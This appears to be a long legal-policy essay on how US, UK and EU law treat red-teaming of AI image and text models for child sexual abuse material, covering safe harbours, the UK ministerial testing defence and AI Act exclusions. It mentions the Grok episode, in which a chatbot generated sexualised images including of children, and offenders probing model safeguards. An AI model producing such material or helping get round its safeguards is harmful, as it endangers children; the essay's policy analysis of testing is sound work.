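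The exclusion covers only images that a computer generated during the test, not real abuse images, which an engineer might want to hold for building a filter or running a relearning test. A third offence in the bill, electronic facilitation of child sexual abuse, also mentions computer-generated images but has no testing exception. This may not matter much, because that offence seems mainly aimed at people who advertise or solicit abuse.

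The exclusion doesn't cover testing for "personal or exploitative purposes". But Arkansas doesn't require testers to register or keep records, so the authorities would usually have to judge a tester's purpose afterwards from whatever evidence existed.

### What Stanford's researchers found

The best evidence on how companies respond to the law comes from the Stanford interview study, which Pfefferkorn and her colleague Shelby Grossman published in May 2025. The researchers conducted the 52 interviews between mid-2024 and early 2025 and reviewed documents from four public school districts, according to Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI CSAM*. They also classified state legislation. Much of the study concerned schools and the "nudify" apps that some pupils use on classmates.

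The Stanford Cyber Policy Center reports that legal risk was hindering red-teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies, which avoid direct tests. Platforms expressed confidence about detecting AI-generated CSAM, as Pfefferkorn recounts in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*. But detecting an abusive image on a platform doesn't show whether a particular developer's model could have made it.

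The uncertainty also affects child protection organisations. Thorn is a charity that builds tools to detect abuse. One of its senior engineers, David Rust-Smith, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if it could, but held back because of "so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky and which parts aren't". When one of its detection models performs badly, Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review CSAM.

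Interviews like these are reasonable evidence that lawyers are discouraging tests, though a company that hadn't bothered to test would also have an interest in blaming the law. The interviews ended in early 2025, and practice may have changed since. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts do red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but it didn't explain how. In her interviews with Mithani and with Landers and colleagues, Pfefferkorn doesn't name a company that prosecutors have charged for testing. A prosecutor would probably be reluctant to bring such a case, but an employee risking a five-year minimum sentence might not want to rely on that reluctance.

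Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow Act. Her model is the REPORT Act of 2024, which made companies keep their reports of CSAM for a year. Stanford researchers had found that the previous period was too short for the police. The REPORT Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. A company could instead negotiate its own agreement with the Justice Department, but Pfefferkorn points out that this wouldn't work for a whole industry.

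### Grok and the argument for a safe harbour

The Grok scandal brought the proposal to a wider audience. Over eleven days in December 2025 and January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot made an estimated three million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them depicting children, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*. Thirty-five attorneys general urged xAI to adopt safeguards immediately. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok and that the European Union opened formal proceedings against X, the social network where it runs. No US regulatory agency had officially responded at that point.

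Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026) summarises an argument Pfefferkorn made in the New York Times on 12 January. She argues that the best way to deal with child abuse imagery made by AI models is to stop the models from producing it, which developers can do only by learning how people manipulate the models and then blocking those methods. In her view, companies hold back from this testing because current law doesn't properly distinguish a developer doing it from a malicious user. She wants Congress to protect responsible testers and hold hearings at once.

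Pfefferkorn compared the situation with computer security. For years, researchers who looked for flaws in other people's systems risked prosecution for hacking. The Justice Department adopted its 2022 policy on good-faith research only after major hacks by Russian adversaries. She fears that Congress will again wait for a disaster before acting, and argues that the Grok episode should be enough.

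The comparison is helpful on timing, but the legal problems differ. Hacking law prohibits unauthorised access, so a company can make a test of its own system lawful by agreeing to it. The 2022 policy mainly helped outsiders who lacked that agreement. Consent can't make creating CSAM lawful, so even a developer testing its own model risks prosecution. A successful CSAM test also leaves an illegal image on the tester's computer, while security testing usually produces nothing illegal to possess. A similar policy for CSAM testing would therefore be a larger concession by prosecutors than the 2022 policy was.

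### Unwilling companies and false testers

Legal protection for testing does not make an unwilling company test. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change, but doubts that xAI wants a much safer model, since the company promotes Grok as "unfiltered". The post expects xAI to treat CSAM as unacceptable but to tolerate almost anything else.

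The figures from the Grok scandal support this reply. Fewer than 1 per cent of the estimated three million images depicted children. A test team could have asked Grok to undress photographs of consenting adult colleagues, and would very likely have discovered the problem without making any CSAM. The ban on CSAM therefore doesn't explain why nobody fixed the problem before release. Pfefferkorn's argument is more convincing for a company that has run the lawful tests and still doesn't know whether its model can combine what it has learned into something illegal.

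A safe harbour might also attract offenders, who could generate abuse images and claim to be testers if caught. Pfefferkorn suggested to Mithani that the law could protect only people employed by or under contract to a particular company. A man with a collection on his home computer could not then gain protection by calling himself a researcher. An offender could still get a job on a test team or set up a company. The rule would also exclude academics who had no contract with the developer. Britain has chosen to have a minister authorise testers instead.

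A testing exemption also faces political obstacles. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see safer red teaming as a gift to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment. She also wrote for Stanford CIS (2025) that appeals to child safety make it very hard to oppose even bad bills. Such appeals probably make an exemption harder to pass, because opponents can describe it as permission for technology companies to make child abuse images.

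### A safe harbour for independent researchers

Longpre and colleagues' 2024 proposal for a safe harbour addresses another obstacle, the terms of service of AI companies. These may forbid outside researchers from testing commercial AI systems for flaws such as bias or leaks of personal data, even though most of these tests involve no illegal material. A company can close the account of a researcher who breaks the terms, or threaten to sue.

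They asked AI companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed rules for disclosing the flaws they found. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for the research. An independent body, such as a university, could help decide who qualified, which would make it harder for a company to favour researchers it liked.

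The proposal drew on a comparison of seven developers' policies, which Stanford HAI describes as "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers often had to choose between waiting on an unresponsive access programme and breaking the company's rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI.

A company could adopt all of this proposal by rewriting its terms, without waiting for Congress. However, an outsider who tested the company's image model for CSAM would still need protection from criminal law.

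Supporters of independent testing also turned to copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, and researchers worried that getting around a model's safeguards might count. The US Copyright Office can recommend exemptions every three years, but in October 2024 it declined to recommend one for AI research. It indicated, however, that some common testing methods probably don't break the rule. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that both the Office and the Justice Department acknowledged a gap in legal protection. It warns that researchers who break encryption to study AI for reasons other than security probably still violate section 1201.

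### Bills of 2025 and 2026

Of the recent federal bills on related problems described here, the Safe Cloud Storage Act has advanced furthest. According to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), senators introduced it in October 2025 and passed it with changes on 20 May 2026, and the House received it the next day and held it at the desk without yet sending it to a committee. The bill would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM under contract for police and prosecutors, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). It would not protect a developer testing its own model. But the Senate's vote shows that legislators will protect private companies that handle this material if the purpose is narrow and a public body has hired them.

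The PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would create a voluntary framework, led by NIST, for finding and removing CSAM from training data, with limited protection from liability, according to Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025). Senator Cornyn, who announced the bill, says that many companies don't screen their data for harmful material because the datasets are so large. The bill would help with cleaning training data, but it is less clear that it would help anyone who needed to generate an image to check whether the cleaning had worked.

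Another bill, the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, would prohibit child pornography produced with AI. On 16 June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it as introduced, with no further progress.

In its April 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed a safe harbour in state law and asked federal policymakers for clear protection for testers who generate images. The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah welcomed the blueprint as a whole in its foreword. OpenAI also recommended that states clarify that deliberately prompting a model for CSAM is a crime even when the model refuses, partly so that prosecutors can act against offenders who "repeatedly test safeguards". Red teams also repeatedly test safeguards, so a state that adopted this recommendation without the safe harbour would leave them worse off than before.

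## How does the United Kingdom's technology testing defence work?

The United Kingdom has decided that a minister should approve testers before they start. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating child abuse images. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary or the Technology Secretary, create defences for authorised testers, and section 112 lists the offences those defences can cover. At the start of October 2026, ministers did not appear to have used this power, so no British tester could yet rely on such a defence.

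When the UK government announced the plan on 12 November 2025, it cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for abuse images online and works to remove them. The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated CSAM between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Each report is a web page, which may hold one image or hundreds, and the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. But the material became more severe, with items in the worst legal category rising from 2,621 to 3,086 and images of children aged two or under rising from 5 to 92.

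### The offence of making an image generator

Section 72 adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 46A. It covers any "thing" made or adapted to create abuse images or facilitate their creation. A thing can be a program, a service or any information in electronic form, so the offence can apply to model weights, small add-on files that customise a model, and websites that generate images on request.

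A British company can commit the offence abroad, so moving a test to a foreign office does not avoid liability. Directors and managers who consent to or connive at their company's offence are guilty too. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, means that a company usually commits any offence its senior managers commit while acting within their authority. A head of safety who ran an unauthorised test could therefore expose the company to prosecution.

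The Home Office says in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise ordinary models for abuse, for instance by training them on abuse images or on pictures of one particular child. The IWF found a web page linking to optimised models depicting 128 named victims.

However, section 46A has no exception for developers, and a factsheet doesn't bind a court. The phrase "for use" probably protects the maker of a general-purpose model, but it offers less protection to an engineer who fine-tunes a copy to test how much abuse imagery it can produce.

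Besides the defences for ignorance and for preventing crime, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* protects people who received a generator without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. It also protects the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and anyone assisting Ofcom with its online safety work. Ofcom could therefore perhaps ask an outside laboratory to examine a generator without a minister's authorisation. A website that stores users' files also commits no offence if it didn't know that a file was a generator and promptly removes or blocks the file once it does know. Suspicion alone doesn't end that protection, although it would end the general defence of ignorance.

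All of these rules concern the generator. The images it produces fall under older statutes, which cause most of the difficulty for testers.

### How ministers can authorise testers

Section 111 defines "technology testing activities" as activities "carried out in the course of, or in connection with, testing technology" for either of two purposes. One is to investigate whether someone may have made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material or facilitate its creation. The other is to test whether anyone could use it to do so. Prohibited material means "anything in relation to which a relevant offence may be committed", and section 112 lists the relevant offences.

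The first purpose suits a charity or government laboratory that has obtained a model from an offenders' forum and wants to know what it is. The second suits a developer with a general image generator that may have capabilities its makers didn't intend. The definition isn't limited to AI, so it could also cover ordinary picture-editing software.

The Bill originally contained a narrower power to test only child sexual abuse (CSA) image-generators. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible for the amendments, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that the replacement would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and other kinds of child abuse material such as advice on grooming. The last addition brings in chatbots that produce only text. A tester who asks a chatbot how to groom a child, and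 gets an answer, may possess what British law calls a paedophile manual.

Section 111 leaves almost everything else to regulations. These can attach conditions to an authorisation and let the minister change, suspend or withdraw it. They can also require testers to pay fees to cover the government's costs, and make breaking a condition an offence punishable by a fine. Ministers must consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within those authorities' powers.

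Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft but do not vote on individual testers. In its November 2025 memorandum, the UK government justified this by calling authorisation "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". It argued that the conditions were likely to be technical, that AI was changing quickly, and that ministers needed to approve new testers promptly to avoid gaps in testing. It also said ministers could authorise people inside the Home Office or another department.

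These are good reasons for keeping technical detail out of an Act, since a computer security rule written in 2026 may be outdated by 2028, but they are weaker reasons for keeping the testers' identities from Parliament. Section 111 doesn't require the minister to publish a list of authorised organisations or the conditions each accepted, although the regulations could add that requirement.

The Home Office was also worried about testers who obtained an authorisation and then seriously breached its safety conditions. It told Parliament that the sensitivity of the material might call for "some form of criminal recourse", limited to a fine, but that it was also exploring other ways to deal with such breaches. Ministers would create the offence only if the finished testing regime needed it.

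The maximum penalty for breaching a condition is a fine, while possessing a generator carries up to five years in prison. But the Act doesn't settle whether a tester who breaches a condition also loses the defence. Regulations could remove it, exposing the tester to the original charge of making or possessing abuse images, or keep it and punish the breach only with a fine. This choice would matter more to a company deciding whether to apply than almost anything else in the regulations. If a late deletion or a faulty log could make its engineers guilty of a sex offence, its lawyers would probably advise against testing even with an authorisation. But a tester who deliberately copied images for private use shouldn't escape with a fine. The regulations could separate these cases by withdrawing the defence only for deliberate or serious breaches.

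### The offences on the list, and two that are missing

For England and Wales, section 112 lists the main offences of making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children, along with the new generator offence and the possession of paedophile manuals. It also lists offences concerning extreme pornography, pornography showing strangulation, obscene publications, and sharing or creating intimate images of adults without consent. The list includes sending indecent messages over a public network, which could matter to a tester working on a rented server.

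Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists, which don't match exactly. For example, the Northern Irish list contains no offence about intimate images of adults. The Scottish version of the generator offence covers only tools for making photographs and images that look like photographs, while the versions elsewhere in the United Kingdom also cover tools for making some drawings and cartoons.

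The list omits two offences that the same Act creates. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a generator of fake intimate images, such as a nudification app. The offence came into force on 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum of three years in prison. It doesn't cover possession, so a laboratory can hold a generator without committing it. But a tester could commit it by fine-tuning a model to see how readily it generates fake nude images of people, or by sending a suspect model to someone else.

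Section 99 has its own defence, which requires the accused to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using the tool to make intimate images without the subject's consent. A tester who works on a disconnected machine, uses photographs of consenting adults and deletes the modified model afterwards has a strong case. An authorised tester who uses photographs of people who haven't consented could have a defence for creating the images, because that offence is on the section 112 list. But the list doesn't include the offence of adapting the tool, and the tester could hardly claim to have taken all reasonable steps to prevent a use that they carried out themselves. They would have to rely on section 99's separate defence for preventing crime.

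Unlike section 46A, the defence also gives developers a reason to test. A company accused of supplying a nudification tool would struggle to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps if it had never checked whether its safeguards worked.

The other missing offence comes from section 107 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which isn't yet in force. It will prohibit possessing or publishing realistic pornography in which a participant is under 16 or is pretending to be. An image of an adult playing a 15-year-old might fall under this offence alone. Anyone with a "legitimate reason" for having the image will have a defence. Authorised testing ought to count as one, but a court would decide.

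Neither omission is likely to stop a careful tester, but both complicate the tester's legal position. In one session with one image model, a tester could have to rely on the section 111 defence for some images, a legitimate reason for others, and proof of reasonable steps for the model itself. Ministers can fix this without a new Act, because section 112 lets them amend the list if Parliament approves. The Home Office asked for that power partly in case later legislation "inadvertently" failed to update the list. It is unclear whether section 99 was left out on purpose.

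### What is in force

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's guide to the Act. Under section 255, sections 111 and 112 came into force automatically two months later, on 29 June. Section 72 takes effect only on a date the Secretary of State chooses. Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice choose the dates for their own versions. The official copy of the Act dated 25 August 2026 still showed section 72 as prospective, meaning not yet in force, and there seems to have been no later order bringing it into force.

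Parliament has passed a ban on adapting a model for this purpose, but police apparently can't enforce it yet. News reports can give a different impression. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (October 2026) reports that the government has already made this illegal.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June, but it only gives ministers a power to make regulations and doesn't itself give testers a defence. The Home Office doesn't appear to have published draft regulations, opened a formal consultation or named any testers, and the Act sets no deadline for doing so. A developer that generates an abuse image in a test today is in the same legal position as before the November 2025 announcement.

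According to the AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the government will authorise a "small number" of organisations, such as AI developers and charities. The institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, plans to work with the Home Office to consult industry, child safety groups, police and academics on the conditions.

For now, a charity that obtains an offender's customised model can probably hold it lawfully if the model contains no abuse images, but can't safely run it to see what it produces. When section 72 starts, holding the model will become an offence too. If the testing regulations aren't ready by then, the charity will have only the defence of preventing crime, which it would have to prove at trial. Ministers could avoid this by bringing section 72 and the testing defence into force on the same day.

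### Does "testing" include repair?

Section 111 doesn't mention removal, which is a problem when engineers want to repair a model with the prohibited output itself, for example by using images the model produced to train it not to produce such images.

An engineer doing this isn't adapting the model to create abuse images, so the generator offence shouldn't apply. But the engineer has to keep the images after the test and probably copy them into a training set. The testing defence covers that only if the retraining is "in connection with" testing.

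There is a fair case that the defence covers using the images to fix a fault, since its wording is broad and ministers plainly expected testing to lead to repairs. Lord Hanson told the House of Lords on 27 November 2025 that the defence could help a company to identify weaknesses and "design out harmful outputs", according to Parallel Parliament. The Home Office also wanted developers to be able to verify their interventions, which they can't do without making those interventions first. It would be strange to let an authorised company make illegal images to find a fault and then prosecute it for using the same images to fix that fault.

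The case against applying the defence to training starts with the requirement that the activity be connected with testing for one of the two listed purposes. A company usually tests a model in order to repair it, not the other way round. Elsewhere in the same Act, Parliament wrote a defence for "prevention, detection or investigation of crime". Section 111 has no word like "prevention", which suggests that the drafters had a narrower activity in mind. English courts sometimes use a minister's statement to interpret an ambiguous law, but only if the statement is clear. Lord Hanson said that the defence would help companies to remove harmful outputs, but he didn't say that they could train on them.

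The argument that the defence applies is stronger for an experiment than for a finished product. If engineers retrain a spare copy on the prohibited images and immediately test whether the method worked, the retraining is a step in a test, but retraining the model they are about to sell is less closely connected with testing. A cautious company could therefore use the images to find out which repair works, then try to carry out the final repair with lawful data, though it might not find a way to do so.

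Ministers may be able to settle the question through regulations. Section 111 allows defences for "persons who are authorised" to carry out testing activities, and doesn't explicitly limit the defence to those activities, so regulations could try to protect an authorised tester's repair work as well. A court might reject that reading, since the Home Office described the power as covering offences committed in the course of testing. A short amendment adding "or removing" to the definition would be safer.

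The definition raises a smaller doubt about repeated tests. The second purpose it lists is testing "whether" someone could use a technology to create prohibited material, and a strict reader could argue that the first illegal image shows that they could. A developer measuring how often its safeguards fail would then lose protection after the first failure. This reading is probably too strict, because the Home Office justified the power by saying that "continuous testing" is critical. The regulations could remove the doubt by stating how many tests an authorisation allows.

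### One company, from suspicion to repaired model

Calder Images is a fictional London company with a general-purpose image generator. A user complains that the model can produce CSAM. Suppose section 72 is in force, ministers have made regulations as wide as section 111 clearly permits, and Calder has an authorisation. The table shows how the law would probably treat each of Calder's next actions.

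| What Calder does | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model while it investigates | No defence needed | Calder built a general tool, not one for use in creating abuse images |
| Tests nudity with photographs of consenting adults | No defence needed | The images are lawful |
| Prompts the model for CSAM and saves the results | Covered | Section 112 lists the offences of making and possessing these images |
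| Fine-tunes a copy to find the most it can do | Covered | The generator offence is on the list, and the training is part of the test |
| Shows the images to an outside expert who has no authorisation | Uncovered for the expert, uncertain for Calder | The defence belongs to authorised persons |
| Uses known abuse images to search the training data for the source | Uncertain | The search may be part of the investigation, or the beginning of the repair |
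| Retrains the model on lawful data | No defence needed | The work involves no illegal material |
| Retrains the model on the prohibited output | Uncertain | The definition names testing but not removal |
| Tests the repaired model again | Covered | It is testing whether the new version can create prohibited material |
| Tries to retrain the capability back into the repaired model | Probably covered | A CSA image-generator is itself prohibited material |
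| Keeps the images to test next year's model | Uncertain | The answer depends on how close the connection to a test must be, and on the conditions |
| Copies the images to a server in the United States | Uncovered | A British defence has no effect on American law |

The relearning test may be lawful, even though it looks like a plain breach of section 46A. Prohibited material includes anything in relation to which a person can commit a listed offence, and possessing an image generator is a listed offence, so the definition seems to cover testing whether someone could use the repaired model to create such a generator. No court has considered this reading, and a company would want the regulations to confirm it.

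Section 111 doesn't mention retention, so it is uncertain whether the defence covers keeping the images. The Bill's earlier power expressly covered "the retention of information" in connection with tests, according to the UK government's memorandum. The words "in connection with" probably cover keeping results while a test programme runs, but a permanent archive of abuse images would be hard to justify on that basis.

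Calder may not get an authorisation, because the government plans to approve only a small number of organisations. In that case, Calder could give its model to an authorised charity, which would run the tests and report the results in words and numbers. Handing over a general-purpose model shouldn't count as supplying an abuse-image generator. Calder's engineers would never see an illegal image, which is better for them, and fewer places would hold such material. But they would have to fix the model from a written description of its failures and wait for the charity to retest it after each attempt. A large developer might go through dozens of versions, and a charity with a few trained staff could slow the work down.

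### Should testing be compulsory?

An authorisation would allow Calder to test its model, but section 111 does not require it to. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, objected to the lack of a requirement on the day of the announcement. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) quotes Rani Govender, the charity's policy manager for child safety online, who welcomed the measure but said "this cannot be optional". She wanted developers to have a duty to use the new provision. The IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, was more positive and called the announcement a potentially "vital step".

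The government doesn't appear to have answered the NSPCC directly. It came closest in August 2026, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, discussed compulsory testing of advanced AI in general. According to ITPro's *Reports*, he told Reuters that the government would consider forcing developers to test before deployment if necessary, but that public safety mattered more than the choice of mechanism. In October, The Free Press Journal quoted him as saying that "nothing is off the table". He said he would judge any proposal by whether it made British people safer.

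The case for compulsion is that an unwilling company has little reason to pay a fee, accept inspections and produce evidence of its product's failures. A duty would also make less careful companies bear the same costs as their careful competitors.

The government can't sensibly require every developer to run tests that it plans to let only a few organisations run. If it authorised hundreds of companies instead, many more people would be making and storing abuse images, and inspectors would have more sites to watch. A better version of the NSPCC's proposal would require developers to have an authorised body test their models. That would need enough authorised bodies to handle the demand. It would also need a threshold, because a student who publishes a small image model can't reasonably face the same duty as a company with millions of users.

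Even a universal duty to test would miss much of the problem. AISI warns that pre-release checks can't fully prevent misuse, particularly when anyone can download the model and run it privately. An offender who trains such a model on abuse images won't submit the result for testing. Developers can make that retraining harder, and a test can measure how much harder, but relearning attacks on other kinds of model have needed few resources, which suggests that a determined offender would often succeed. AISI and Thorn have published a voluntary protocol for developers and model-hosting websites, which covers monitoring, access controls and training data as well as testing.

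The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. The Free Press Journal reports 6,310 still images, compared with just over 4,500. These figures count the images that the IWF's analysts found and assessed, which depends partly on where they looked. They don't show which models produced the images, so they can't show how many of them compulsory testing would have prevented. Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, responded to the findings by backing calls for "binding legislation on AI" that would require companies to develop safer models.

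The government may end up creating pressure to test through online safety law. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that this law covers social networks and search engines but leaves out many standalone chatbots. On 16 February 2026, after the Grok scandal, ministers announced that they would close this gap. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets them impose duties on AI services concerning illegal content, including duties about how companies design the services. A company legally required to reduce the risk of its chatbot producing CSAM would have a strong reason to test whether the chatbot can do so. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have put draft regulations before it by then.

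## How does European Union law leave room for testing banned systems?

The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, doesn't restrict most testers because it regulates products. Article 5 lists prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation and scoring people on their social behaviour. For most of them, it bans placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it, but it doesn't ban building one. A developer can therefore create a system with a prohibited function and study it without the ministerial authorisation that Britain plans to require for CSAM tests.

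A company places a system on the market when it first supplies the system in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. It puts a system into service when, for the system's intended purpose, it supplies the system to a customer for first use or starts using it itself. A company that moves a banned system from the laboratory into its own daily work can therefore breach Article 5 without selling anything.

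### The exclusions for research and testing

Two scope exclusions make this freedom explicit. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces one of them, Article 2(8), which places "any research, testing or development activity" outside the Act until someone puts the system on the market or into service. This exclusion covers finding a capability, removing it and checking the result, and the developer doesn't have to register or show a safety purpose.

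Article 2(6) has no such end date, but it covers only systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university could run a deliberately flawed model for years under this rule. A company that later built the same model into a product would lose the exemption. Recital 25, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that researchers must still follow professional standards and other EU law.

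Neither exclusion permits experiments on the public. Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning a trial of the system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Fifty hired testers attacking a model on the company's own machines are probably doing laboratory work. Sending a trial version to 50,000 users is real-world testing, even if the company calls it something else.

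The Act has a separate procedure for real-world trials of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised this procedure. The revised procedure applies "without prejudice to the prohibitions under Article 5", so a company can't use it to test a banned system on real people.

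Section 2.5.3 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) covers research. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission confirms there that the Act doesn't apply to research, development and laboratory testing before release. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* concludes that the exclusions can permit otherwise prohibited practices. On this reading, a company could build a manipulative chatbot to learn how to detect manipulation, provided it kept the chatbot in the laboratory. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they follow the Act's wording closely enough that a court would probably agree.

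### The ban on intimate imagery and CSAM

The Omnibus added two prohibitions to Article 5, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns systems that generate or alter CSAM.

Neither ban was in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces them to the positions the Council and Parliament adopted during the 2026 negotiations. The digital rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the bans and bypassed the Act's own procedure for reviewing Article 5. The Commission is still working out some details. It has published draft guidelines and will take comments on them until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels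 Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

A provider, the company that supplies a system, can breach either ban in two ways. The first is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The second applies to general-purpose tools, and requires two things to be true at once:

- The system's design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
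- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The Irish law firm William Fry concludes in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that capability alone doesn't trigger the prohibition. The European Parliament and Council state in recital 12 that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the general technical capability to generate or alter images, video and audio. A general image model that could produce CSAM is lawful to sell, but only if its safeguards are good enough.

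Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning training data, refusal training, output filters and detection of abuse. These safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. A provider can hardly show this without testing, so the ban puts pressure on providers to test, though it doesn't expressly require them to.

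It is unclear how much testing is enough. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital accepts safeguards that sufficiently reduce it, and neither specifies an acceptable failure rate. A regulator might consider 3,000 tests without a failure enough for a small research tool but far too few for an app with millions of users.

The meaning of "significant technical modification" will matter just as much. If fine-tuning counts as significant, a provider can comply by using safeguards that a few steps of further training would undo, and doesn't have to run relearning tests. If loading a small add-on file doesn't count, the provider of an openly published model has to consider what its customers' add-ons will do. Recital 12 applies the same limit to people who circumvent safeguards, so providers must expect clever prompts but perhaps not retraining.

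The penalties are large enough for companies to care about these questions. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

### Testing a system after its release

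Article 2(8) stops covering tests once the system is on the market, but providers still need to test it. They have to correct reported misuse, and they can't confirm a reported fault without trying to reproduce it. The exclusion probably applies again to a repaired version that they haven't yet released, but it doesn't cover the version customers are already using.

Anyone who tests a released system is using it, and Article 5 prohibits use "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material". The ban doesn't cover accidental generation, but this doesn't exempt a red team that generates the material deliberately.

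For intimate images of adults, testers can avoid the problem by using photographs of colleagues who explicitly consent. For CSAM, the ban has an exception where "a 'without right' defence applies under national law". The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 13 that this exception covers legitimate red-teaming and evaluation to assess whether a system complies with the prohibition.

Recital 13 probably doesn't create a testing exemption for the whole EU. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create rights by itself. The exception in Article 5 depends on a defence that already exists in national law, so recital 13 can't protect testers if their country's criminal code gives them no defence. Even on a generous reading, the recital covers only tests of compliance with this ban. An academic studying how models acquire the capability might not qualify, and the recital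 doesn't mention using the resulting images to repair a model.

### Criminal law still applies

A test can fall outside the AI Act and still be a crime. Recital 15 of the Omnibus states that the bans "do not preclude prosecution" under other law, including criminal law, although countries must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct. Similarly, the exclusion in Article 2(8) exempts an activity from the AI Act but not from other laws.

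Member states write the relevant criminal law, but a 2011 EU directive sets minimum standards for it. They must punish people who produce, acquire or possess CSAM "without right", and the directive leaves them some freedom to decide who has a right. Its preamble mentions material with a medical or scientific purpose, and possession by authorities investigating crime. A country may therefore protect AI testers, but it doesn't have to.

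The EU is replacing this directive. Mazzantini's *Child pornography* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement, which both institutions still had to formally approve. The agreed text would make it a crime to design, adapt or distribute an AI system intended to generate CSAM, according to Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse*. The children's rights network ECPAT adds in *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead* that the new definition of CSAM clearly covers AI-generated content, even when someone makes it for personal use.

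The new offence would go further than the AI Act because it applies to making a system as well as supplying it. Like the similar British offence, it requires intention, which probably protects developers of general-purpose models better than testers who fine-tune a copy.

EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* lists a clear exemption for hotlines among the agreement's main points, but none for AI testers. The final text may still protect authorised bodies more widely, or let member states do so through the words "without right". Either way, member states would have to write the new rules into their criminal codes before a tester could rely on them.

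### One test in Munich

Suppose a Munich company is about to release an image generator like the fictional Calder Images' model and suspects that it can produce CSAM. The main German offence is in section 184b of the Criminal Code. Under the version adopted in 2024, possessing a realistic image carries three months to five years in prison, even if the scene never happened.

Section 184b exempts acts that serve only to carry out state tasks, tasks agreed with a competent public authority, or official or professional duties. The table shows how the two laws would probably apply.

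| What the company does | AI Act | Section 184b |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the unreleased model and saves a realistic image | Outside the Act | Possession, unless the exception applies |
| Shows the image to the engineer repairing the model | Outside the Act | Giving another person access, unless the exception applies |
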